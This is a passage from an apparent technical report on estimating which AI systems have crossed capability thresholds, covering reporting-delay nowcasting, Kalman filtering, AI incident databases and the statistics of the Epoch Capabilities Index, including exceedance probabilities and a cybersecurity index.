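The second term is the expected number of crossings not yet known, and it stays above zero when $n$ is zero. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, the prior mean is five crossings. If no crossings are known after a month, the estimate is 3.3. If one is known, the estimate is 5, the same as from the simple formula. If three are known, the estimate is 8.3, while the simple formula gives 15.

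However, the estimate now depends heavily on the prior. The next table shows the estimate under three priors for a cohort with no known crossings.

| Prior | Expected crossings not yet known | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 5, fairly firm ($\alpha=5$, $\beta=1$) | 3.3 | 92% |
| Average of 5, vague ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=5$) | 2.0 | 67% |
| Average of 1, vague ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=1$) | 0.7 | 40% |

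Two analysts who have read the same reports could give a government probabilities of 92% and 40% that at least one recent system is above the threshold, without either making a mistake, because they started with different priors. They should at least publish those priors so that the government can see why they disagree.

Epidemiologists can base much of their prior for this week's case count on last week's. McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, do this with a random walk, in which the logarithm of each week's expected number of cases equals the previous week's plus a random step. They tested the model on dengue fever in Puerto Rico, where laboratories processed only about 4% of cases in the week the patient fell ill. In their comparison, the published software for Höhle and an der Heiden's method made no estimate in weeks without a first report,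 so it covered 55% of the weeks. The random-walk model covered all of them. In the weeks where both gave an estimate, the random-walk model's typical error relative to the true count was 0.46, compared with 1.24 for the software.

Their results for flu-like illness show that a method can give good estimates but misleading margins of error. About 82% of those cases were reported the same week, and the older method's best estimates were slightly more accurate than the random-walk model's. But its 95% intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true number, while the random-walk model's intervals always did.

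The random walk suits an infection because this week's patients caught it from last week's. AI systems do not spread this way, but some continuity is reasonable to expect because developers buy similar chips and copy each other's methods. Assuming continuity helps least with the first crossing of a new threshold, because every earlier count is zero and a model that relies on recent counts will keep estimating about zero. McGough and colleagues' model also did badly at sudden changes. In August 1998 and August 2010, the number of first reports jumped by 16 and 17 after quiet periods, and the model greatly overestimated the number of cases before its estimates corrected a week later.

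### The ragged edge

Economists estimating the current quarter's growth face a slightly different problem. The official figure comes out after the quarter ends, and the monthly indicators they might use in its place arrive on different dates. The latest rows of their table therefore have entries in some columns and blanks in others, which they call a ragged edge. The score matrix has a ragged edge too, because soon after release a system may have scores for abstract reasoning and professional tasks but none yet in the other columns.

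Wilsens and colleagues list dynamic factor models among the standard tools. Giannone, Reichlin and Small set out an influential version in 2008. A factor model assumes that many indicators move together because each partly reflects one hidden quantity, or a few of them:

$$x_{i,t} = c_i + \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t}, \qquad f_t = f_{t-1} + g + u_t$$

In a version for AI, $f_t$ could be the general capability of the frontier in month $t$, and $x_{i,t}$ the best result on benchmark $i$ that month. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly results on the benchmark depend on general capability, and $c_i$ is the benchmark's starting level. The frontier rises by $g$ in an average month, and $e$ and $u$ are random errors. Item response theory, which fits systems and benchmarks to one scale, similarly assumes a hidden ability.

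The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of $f_t$. It predicts this month's value from last month's, then corrects the prediction with the results received so far, weighting each by its reliability. Suppose last month's estimate was 150 points on a capability scale, with a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4). Suppose also that the frontier normally gains 1 point a month and that the unpredictable part of monthly progress has a variance of 5. This month's prediction is then 151, with a variance of $4 + 5 = 9$.

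One new benchmark result now arrives, which by itself would put the frontier at 157, with an error variance of 16. The weight on the new result, called the gain, is

$$K = \frac{9}{9 + 16} = 0.36$$

The updated estimate is $151 + 0.36 \times (157 - 151) = 153.2$. Its variance is $(1 - 0.36) \times 9 = 5.8$, so its standard deviation is 2.4. A second result in the same month would update the estimate in the same way, starting from 153.2. The calculation skips any benchmark with no result, so the ragged edge does not complicate the arithmetic.

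If the threshold is at 155, the exceedance probability is 9% after the prediction and 22% after the update. If a month passes without any news, the filter keeps 151 and predicts 152 for the following month, with a variance of 14, and the exceedance probability rises from 9% to 21%. Two months without news therefore lead to nearly the same probability as one strong result, because progress probably continued while nobody was publishing and the uncertainty grew.

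Skipping a missing result is safe only if its absence carries no information. The standard filter treats a score that is missing because of a statistics office's publication calendar the same as one a developer withheld because it was bad. The filter also assumes steady movement, which fits the frontier only roughly, because the frontier jumps when a new system appears and stays flat in between. A benchmark's loading falls as the benchmark saturates, and an analyst who keeps the old loading will mistake saturation for a halt in progress.

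### Reports that never come

Delay correction estimates how many crossings will eventually become known. The models of Wilsens and colleagues assume that every event gets reported within some maximum delay, so the reporting probabilities add up to 1. A system that nobody ever tests doesn't appear in the reporting triangle, so the triangle is the same however many such systems exist.

Even a national health database has this problem. Höhle and an der Heiden had 827 confirmed cases of the kidney complication, but only 658 of them, about 80%, had a date of admission to hospital. The records stated that 101 of the other 169 patients had been in hospital, but without admission dates, waiting longer would not have added them to the daily curve that the method was trying to complete. Sometimes analysts exclude cases themselves. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024), which applies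 the method to stolen personal data, left out breaches that took more than a year to be discovered, so it estimates only how many breaches will be discovered within a year.

The sensible approach is to use delay correction for results that are still to come and worst-case bounds for those that will never arrive. If the three cohorts in the first example contain 50 systems, and the analyst judges that nobody will ever test 8 of them, the estimate of 20 crossings covers the other 42. The total is then between 20 and 28, before allowing for error in the estimate of 20.

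### Few releases and shifting delays

McGough and colleagues used data on about 53,000 dengue cases and 2.77 million cases of flu-like illness. Epoch's table has 264 AI systems, and only a small part of them will have crossed any threshold worth worrying about. If the 20% share in the first example were based on 10 past crossings, 2 of which became known within a month, its 95% interval would run from about 3% to 56%. The single known crossing in the youngest cohort could then imply a total of anywhere from 2 to 40 crossings.

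A short record also makes it hard to estimate the number of crossings and the speed of reporting separately. One known crossing after a month is equally consistent with five crossings reported slowly and two reported quickly. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, treat this as a problem of identification, meaning that different explanations can fit the same data. They estimate some quantities from a related group with a longer history and apply them to the group with the short record. An AI analyst could estimate the delays from a popular mathematics benchmark and apply them to a hacking test, but this works only if results for the two appear at similar speeds. That seems doubtful for the tests that matter most, since Anthropic's safeguards blocked nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions.

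Reporting delays change over time. On May 23, 2011, during the German outbreak, the authorities asked health departments to pass on suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and reports sped up. Höhle and an der Heiden extended their model to allow for this change. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) let delays vary over time and with the day of the week. McGough and colleagues note that such changes are rarely known in real time. When they simulated flu data with faster reporting in busy weeks, their model's typical relative error rose from 0.07 to 0.30.

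AI evaluators sometimes know the date of a change. The start and end dates of Claude Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 were public, so an analyst could include those 19 days in a statistical model. Early access is harder to account for because a developer may give it to an evaluator for one release and not the next.

A common remedy is to estimate the delays from recent data only. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* evaluated McGough and colleagues' method in the spring of 2020 and found that a two-week window worked better than a three-week one. The median delay in New York was 2 days, so two weeks of data included many complete reports. For dengue, where reports arrived much more slowly, McGough and colleagues found a relative error of about 0.6 with windows of 12 weeks or more, but 7.4 with a five-week window. AI results can take months and there are few of them,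 so a window short enough to follow the latest change in evaluators' habits might contain almost no results.

### Using the list of known systems

Analysts of public AI systems have an advantage over epidemiologists, who don't know how many people are ill. The analysts have a list of releases, and the number of crossings can't exceed the number of systems on it. The simple formula, which divides known crossings by the share expected to have been reported so far, ignores this limit. For a cohort of four systems with one known crossing and a share of 20%, it gives five crossings.

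It makes more sense to work system by system and ask what silence about each one implies. Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold before any news, and that if it does, there is a 20% chance that the fact is public within a month. The month passes without a result. If evaluators publish at the same speed whatever they find, the silence is uninformative and the probability stays at 50%. If they publish only crossings, it falls to

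$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} = 44\%$$

If reassuring results have a 60% chance of being public within a month, while worrying ones still have a 20% chance, the 1 in the denominator becomes 0.4 and the probability rises to 67%. This is again the problem of data missing not at random, but here an analyst can calculate its effect. Choosing between 44% and 67% requires knowing how developers behave when they get an unwelcome result, and the dates of published scores don't contain that information.

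Epidemiologists can also check their estimates once an outbreak is over, as Höhle and an der Heiden did by scoring theirs against the nearly complete record of dated admissions. Economists can check theirs against the official growth figure when it is published. AI analysts can check a predicted benchmark score when the actual score is reported, but they can't check an estimate of a system's true capability this way because nobody later publishes the true value.

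### Nowcasting AI incidents

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried delay correction on the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The database is a public collection built largely on media reports of events in which an AI system did harm or nearly did, so its counts reflect how widely people use AI and what journalists cover, as well as what systems can do.

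For deepfakes, which are faked images, sound or video of real people, they had 296 incidents. Since 2021 the median delay had been one day, and 97.7% of incidents were in the database within four months. They corrected the last four months upwards and capped the multiplier for the most recent month at five, which assumes that at least 20% of incidents are always known. The cap prevents absurdly high estimates when the share of incidents known is very small, but a month with no recorded incidents stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

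The data also included 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean delay was 170 days, and 57% of the months had no incident. California's records allowed an unusual check on these counts, because the state requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 on, the database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions.

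The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12. If late reporting were the main reason, shifting one series by a few months should have brought them into line. The best shift, of two months, raised the correlation only to 0.20, and no shift of up to six months in either direction gave a statistically significant result. Abraham and colleagues conclude that delay was not the primary cause. Part of the mismatch arises because the database includes incidents outside California and events that are not collisions. Much of the rest probably comes from what journalists choose to cover. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its self-driving cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to nearly zero in the state's records, while the incident database showed a rise because coverage had surged.

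*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that incident databases probably still give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is a fair use of a total, but the Cruise case shows that a lower bound can rise while the true total is falling. Abraham and colleagues fell back on people who knew the industry, who could identify from the individual reports when companies had entered or left the Californian market. The statistical model had not detected these changes from the counts.

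## Capability scales fitted to published scores

Delay correction estimates how many systems have crossed a threshold, but identifying them requires comparing systems that took different tests. Examiners compare students who sat different exams using item response theory (IRT), a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to AI systems, using the method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. Epoch AI discloses in its *Overview* that Google DeepMind, whose systems the index ranks, funded that paper and that some DeepMind researchers worked on it. Epoch holds full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the fit.

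### How stitching works

The index applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C_m$ is the capability of system $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope.

The analyst knows only the scores and has to estimate everything on the right-hand side at once. Ho and colleagues' table had about five scores for each unknown value.

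Stitching means placing systems tested on different benchmarks on one scale through the systems and benchmarks that overlap. Suppose an old system scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new system scores 73% on a hard one, and neither was tested on the other's benchmark. A third system scored 82% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. If every slope is 1, the third system is 1.5 units above the easy benchmark and 1.5 units below the hard one, so the two benchmarks are 3 units apart. The old system is level with the easy benchmark and the new system is 1 unit above the hard one, so the new system is 4 units more capable than the old one.

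That answer assumes the third system is typical. If it were unusually good at the hard benchmark's subject and scored 28% there, the gap between the benchmarks would shrink to about 2.5 units, and the gap between the old and new systems to about 3.5. A real fit uses all the overlapping systems, which partly averages out such quirks, but does so poorly where few systems overlap. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, sparse overlap is also why values from Anthropic's private version of the index, which relies heavily on internal benchmarks, are not comparable with Epoch's.

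Examiners usually fit IRT to individual questions. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question with partial credit, because most published results give only a total score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, so it can use results for individual questions.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

The analyst has to set the scale's zero and unit by convention, much as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water, because the scores alone don't determine them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

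Ho and colleagues used a benchmark for this. They gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch uses those two systems as its anchors and sets them at 130 and 150, so a value on any other version of the scale converts as

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Converting the 2025 paper's values shows how well they have held up against Epoch AI's table of September 1, 2026:

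| System | Converted from the 2025 paper | September 2026 table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

Most of the differences are about a point, which is reassuring given how many systems and benchmarks Epoch added in between. Opus 4's score changed the most, perhaps partly because the paper's figure is for a setting with limited reasoning, whereas Epoch keeps a system's best result on each benchmark.

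The two anchors have no margin of error because Epoch fixes their scores by definition, and every other interval describes a system's position relative to them. In the September table, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is right next to GPT-5, the upper anchor. It is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, about 12 points above that anchor, and 39 points wide for a small 2023 model at 54. Distance from the anchors isn't the only cause, since these systems also differ in how many scores they have and on which tests. But if Epoch moved the upper anchor to a newer system, the intervals near that system would shrink even with no new evidence about it.

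A single ECI value has no meaning by itself. As a rough guide, Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### From a score back to a capability

Solving the equation for capability gives

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the ARC-AGI benchmark of abstract reasoning at a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a score of 72%, the odds are 0.72/0.28 = 2.57, whose natural logarithm is 0.944. Dividing by 0.21 gives 4.5, so the system's implied capability is 145.4 + 4.5, or about 150.

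The next table shows what happens if the score could be wrong by three percentage points either way.

| ARC-AGI score | Implied ECI | Range for an error of ±3 points | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 144.8 to 146.0 | 1.1 |
| 72% | 149.9 | 149.2 to 150.6 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 159.4 | 157.0 to 163.9 | 6.9 |

The same error in the score produces six times as much uncertainty about capability at a score of 95% as at 50%. Most of the added uncertainty lies above the best estimate, so a saturated benchmark is especially poor for ruling out that a system is much more capable than that estimate suggests. A score of 100% gives no finite estimate of capability, so Epoch treats it as 99.9%, which on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of about 178.

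A benchmark's slope also affects how well it distinguishes systems of similar capability. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI better distinguishes systems near 145. For two systems at 160 and 165, the curves predict ARC-AGI scores of 96% and 98%, and WeirdML scores of 76% and 83%. WeirdML distinguishes these two better, provided its results aren't much noisier.

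### Least squares and the Bayesian method

Ho and colleagues fitted their curves by least squares. They found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty to discourage extreme values. This takes a computer a few seconds and gives one best estimate for each unknown. To get error bars, they shifted one system's capability until the total misfit rose by 5%. These bars show how tightly the scores constrain a value, but they have no probability attached, so an analyst can't use them to calculate the probability that a system exceeds a threshold.

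They suspected that the fit overestimated the difficulty of their hardest benchmarks. Few systems had scored well on those tests, so nearly all the results lay on the flat bottom of the curve, where very different difficulty estimates fit almost equally well. If so, the first system to do well on a new benchmark may get too high a capability estimate until other systems also do well on it.

Epoch's present method is Bayesian. It produces a probability distribution for every unknown, and a system's published ECI is the mean of the distribution for its capability. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and, given the statistical model, has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Capability and difficulty start from wide, flat priors. The slopes share a spread estimated from the data, so results from other benchmarks help estimate the slope of a benchmark with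 few results. Epoch makes no assumptions about release dates, developers or computing power, so unlike the Kalman filter, the index has no built-in upward trend for the frontier.

To describe how actual scores scatter around the curve, Epoch uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is the score that the curve predicts, then

$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(\mu\kappa,\ (1-\mu)\kappa\bigr), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1 - 4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

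and the standard deviation is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The quantity $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at a predicted score of 50%, and the noise shrinks towards either end. A benchmark with a noise of 3 percentage points at 50% would have only 1.3 at 95%. On ARC-AGI, an error of 1.3 points either way at 95% spans about 2.7 ECI points, where the fixed error of 3 points spanned 6.9. Saturation still more than doubles the uncertainty, but the damage is smaller than the table above suggests. That relies on the top of the benchmark being sound. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong and nobody has corrected for them, a score of 97% may be perfect.

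Epoch now includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after adjustments such as those for faulty questions. If a system qualifies, Epoch also uses its scores outside this range. On average, ARC-AGI scores fall within the range only for systems with index values between about 135 and 156, and WeirdML scores for those between about 118 and 173. The rule excludes systems whose scores provide little information about their capability, but it could also exclude an extremely good one. A system that scored above 90% on everything except three very hard benchmarks would get no index value, so an analyst who looked only at the index would miss it.

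### From an interval to an exceedance probability

The September table gives Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch computed the table's intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scale many times to resampled data. Strictly, the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with different data. If we treat it as the middle 90% of a normal distribution for the system's true value, the standard deviation is the interval's width divided by 3.29, or about 1.98 points.

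No developer or government has to accept a threshold in ECI points for the arithmetic to work. Take invented thresholds of 160 and 163, and the four systems with the highest values in that table:

| System | ECI | 90% interval | Chance above 160 | Chance above 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 90% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 83% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 82% | 21% |
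| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 73% | 13% |

All four best estimates are below 163, but the expected number of systems above 163 is about one. The chance that at least one of the four is above 163 is about 68% if their errors are independent, and could be as low as 40% if the errors are fully shared. The true chance is probably between these figures, because the systems share many benchmarks and the same anchors.

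The normal approximation works here because the intervals are nearly symmetrical. It fails for Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model with a best estimate of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Treating that interval as symmetrical gives a 12% chance that the model is above 150. Putting half the probability on each side of the best estimate, and stretching the upper half to match the interval's upper end, gives 23%.

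Anyone with access to Epoch's Bayesian fit can skip the approximation. The standard run produces 4,000 draws, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that is plausible given the scores. If a system is above the threshold in 1,600 of them, its exceedance probability is 40%. The fraction of draws in which at least one system is above the threshold gives the probability that any has crossed it, and this accounts for errors that systems share through the fit. It can't account for errors outside the fit, such as leaked answers that raised every system's scores.

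### How the values change as results arrive

Epoch fits all the values together, so a system's ECI can change when other systems or benchmarks are added. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 ranked first among 198 systems with 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. By September 1 Fable 5 had risen to 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro to 161.7. Evaluators regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, so new results for it may have contributed to its rise. But GPT-5.5 Pro, which comes from a different developer, rose by a similar amount, which suggests that much of the change came from refitting the scale. The index used 41 benchmarks in June, and Epoch's later list has 59.

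The best estimate for Fable 5 would have crossed a fixed threshold of 162 during the summer, from below to above, although the model had not changed. A rule written in index points should therefore name the edition of the index it uses, or set the threshold relative to a particular system, whose score would move in the same refit.

Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was always slim. Given the September intervals and assuming independent errors, the chance that Fable 5 was actually more capable by this measure is about 61%. Both have since lost the top places, and later in September GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points. If their values are about as uncertain as Fable 5's, the chance that Astra was actually ahead is roughly three in four.

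That ranking doesn't cover the autumn's releases. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead a different index, run by Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. This makes Fable 5.2 a strong candidate for the top of the ECI as well, but the two indices have had different leaders before.

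### The choice of benchmarks

Astra led the ECI in September but came fourth on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives it a score of 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7, Claude Opus 5 at 63.1 and Fable 5 at 62.1. On the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) used in its report on Astra that month, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53. An analyst could therefore name Astra, Fable 5.1 or neither as the leader, depending on which published average they used. For a threshold near the frontier, the choice of benchmarks can matter as much as the statistical error.

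The case for a single index is that benchmarks mostly rank systems similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, two benchmarks with that correlation put a randomly chosen pair of systems in the same order about 77% of the time. Benchmarks in different categories also tend to agree. Epoch's summary gives a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, although its description of the analysis reverses these figures. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from them, and the lowest correlation is only 0.46.

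These correlations are good evidence that there is a broad capability to estimate. They are weaker evidence that the index can distinguish between the best few systems released around the same time, because much of the correlation comes from differences between old and new systems.

Ho and colleagues also examined the scores that their curves predicted poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. Epoch later named a second component in benchmark scores, alongside general capability, "Claudiness".

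A general index treats an unusual strength of this kind as noise around the curve, which is why it tends to understate specialists.

### Several abilities instead of one

The problem is clearer when the table includes people. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles but score about what they would get by guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many AI systems do well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI. If each benchmark has one difficulty and each test-taker one ability, no set of values can reproduce both patterns.

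A version of the index from the summer of 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. The predicted score is

$$g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Bigr)$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is test-taker $m$'s ability on axis $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ draws on that ability, $d_b$ is the difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from pure guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. Because the abilities add up, a strong one can compensate for a weak one.

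The four axes corresponded to abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and old question-answering tests. By this estimate, on scientific knowledge AI systems had passed every human group, including committees of experts, with probabilities between 85% and 95%. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not experts. On long practical tasks the best systems were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist.

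The science axis draws heavily on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a question set about knowledge relevant to weapons, so it measures something much closer to OpenAI's biological threshold than a general index does. On the biology part, the best system scored 87.5% and specialists in the field scored 60.5%. But the questions reward broad recall, and a system can know more than any one specialist without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

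Fitting more axes takes more data, and with only about 6% of the table filled, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the rest, mostly on the axis for long practical tasks. An analyst who used one of those four would report that AI systems were about to pass every human group on that axis, while the other six runs showed them passing the highest group well into 2027.

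In 2024, evaluators stopped running most of the tests behind the old question-answering axis, so the fit places recent systems on that axis almost entirely by assumption. The four-axis model did predict left-out scores much better than a single-axis model, but that comparison doesn't test how well it locates a threshold.

### An index for one domain

A simpler way to deal with specialised skill is to fit the same equation to the benchmarks of one field. Epoch does this for mathematics and software engineering and puts the results on the general scale. A system with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical system with a general value of 160. Epoch requires at least two benchmarks per system in each field, and when there are only two, an unusual result on one can change the value a lot.

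Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, many of them outside the general ECI. The index put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). It could include a restricted system like Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, because the developer and selected testers had published enough hacking results.

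Mythos Preview clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on newer hacking tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which systems must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some observers had argued that it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch found two reasons for the disagreement. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview: an early one that was very close to GPT-5.5, and the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the first comparisons also relied on benchmarks such as Cybench that both systems had nearly saturated.

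Those tests can also saturate quickly. By September, according to noze, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A cyber index that kept only the old version could not have measured any further progress.

The analyst also has to decide what score to treat as the maximum. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the required kind of attack, so Epoch sets the ceiling at 65%. Astra's raw score of 42.4%, as reported by noze, would then be adjusted to 65%, or to 85% if the ceiling were 50%. Epoch found that its June results did not depend on the exact ceiling as long as it was at least 50%, but the choice is likely to matter more as scores approach the ceiling.

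Sometimes a relevant result doesn't fit into the index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other system completed it. Epoch left this result out because it needed the average number of steps completed, which AISI had not published. A single complete attack may be more informative to someone applying a threshold than a small change in an average.

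Even a domain index covers only part of its domain. Epoch's cyber benchmarks mostly measure how well a system exploits a known flaw, and at the time there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Evidence from software companies about finding flaws was mixed. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but in curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws and that its advantage in finding them was much less clear. The index would support a judgement about which systems exceed a threshold for exploiting flaws, but would provide little evidence about their ability to find them.

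### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal

Epoch says that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Critics object that the equal spacing comes from the equation, not the data. The scores show that one system does better than another, and the logistic curve converts that difference into a distance. Another S-shaped curve can fit about as well but give different distances.

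Suppose an analyst replaces the logistic curve for ARC-AGI with one based on the normal distribution, adjusted so that scores of 50% and 72% still imply capabilities of 145.4 and 149.9. A score of 95% then implies 158.1 instead of 159.4, and a score of 99% implies 163.4 instead of 167.3. The order of the systems stays the same, but a system scoring 99% is about 4 points closer to those scoring 50% and 72%. Fitting all the benchmarks together would reduce the difference, because a system near the ceiling of one test usually scores in the middle of another.

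The choice of benchmarks can also exaggerate progress on the scale. Evaluators design new benchmarks to separate the systems they expect next, and many introduced since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same kinds of task that developers were training reasoning models to do. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The critics accept that scores rose faster but argue that part of the acceleration may have come from benchmarks shifting towards tasks the new models do best. The equation can separate progress in systems from changes in benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

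The apparent pace of progress also depends on the units. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a steady gain of 14 points a year means a sevenfold increase in the time horizon every year. Progress that is linear in points is then exponential in time horizon, and the scores alone don't establish which scale better describes capability itself.

This objection matters little for deciding whether a system exceeds a threshold such as "at least as capable as system X", because stretching or squeezing the scale moves the system and the threshold together and hardly changes the exceedance probability. It matters much more for claims about distance and speed. The estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead depends on a straight trend line, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Any forecast of when the frontier will reach a threshold that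 no system has yet crossed also depends on a straight trend line.

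## Tests of how well missing results can be recovered

A capability scale can closely match the published scores and still predict the missing ones poorly. To test its predictions, researchers need to leave some known scores out of the calculation and compare them with the scale's estimates.

Researchers test these methods in three ways. In a hold-out test, they delete some published scores, fit the method to the rest, and compare its predictions with the deleted scores. In a backtest, they use only the data available at a chosen past date and compare the predictions with later results. In a simulation, they invent systems with known abilities, generate scores from them, and check whether the method recovers those abilities.

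Hold-out tests usually hide scores at random, so the hidden scores resemble the rest. A backtest, which predicts later results from earlier ones, is closer to an analyst's real job because new systems are often stronger than any the method has seen. Nobody knows the true capability of a real system, so only a simulation can check an estimate of it. The simulation's results apply only where conditions resemble the simulated ones.

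### Fitting scores and predicting them

Ho and colleagues report how well their scale reproduces the scores in their table. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, meaning that the fitted curves accounted for 71% of the variation, and 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40. The curves were fitted to these same scores, so this is not a hold-out test. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.71 leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Errors on scores outside the fit would probably be larger.

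They did hold data back when they linked the scale to METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on a random 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%, which gave an R² of 0.85. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few.

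This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks gives a better measure of general ability than most single benchmarks do. But a random split leaves most of the held-out models between the fitted ones in date and ability, so predicting their results is much easier than predicting those of a model stronger than all the fitted ones.

### Matrix completion on a small table

Matrix completion fills in the blanks in a table by assuming that a few hidden quantities account for most of its entries. The table below has three invented systems and three invented benchmarks. The numbers in brackets are steps in ability, where 50% correct is zero and each step up triples the odds of a correct answer.

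| System | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% (1) | 90% (2) | 75% (1) |
| B | 25% (−1) | 10% (−2) | 25% (−1) |
| C | 63% (0.5) | 75% (1) | missing |

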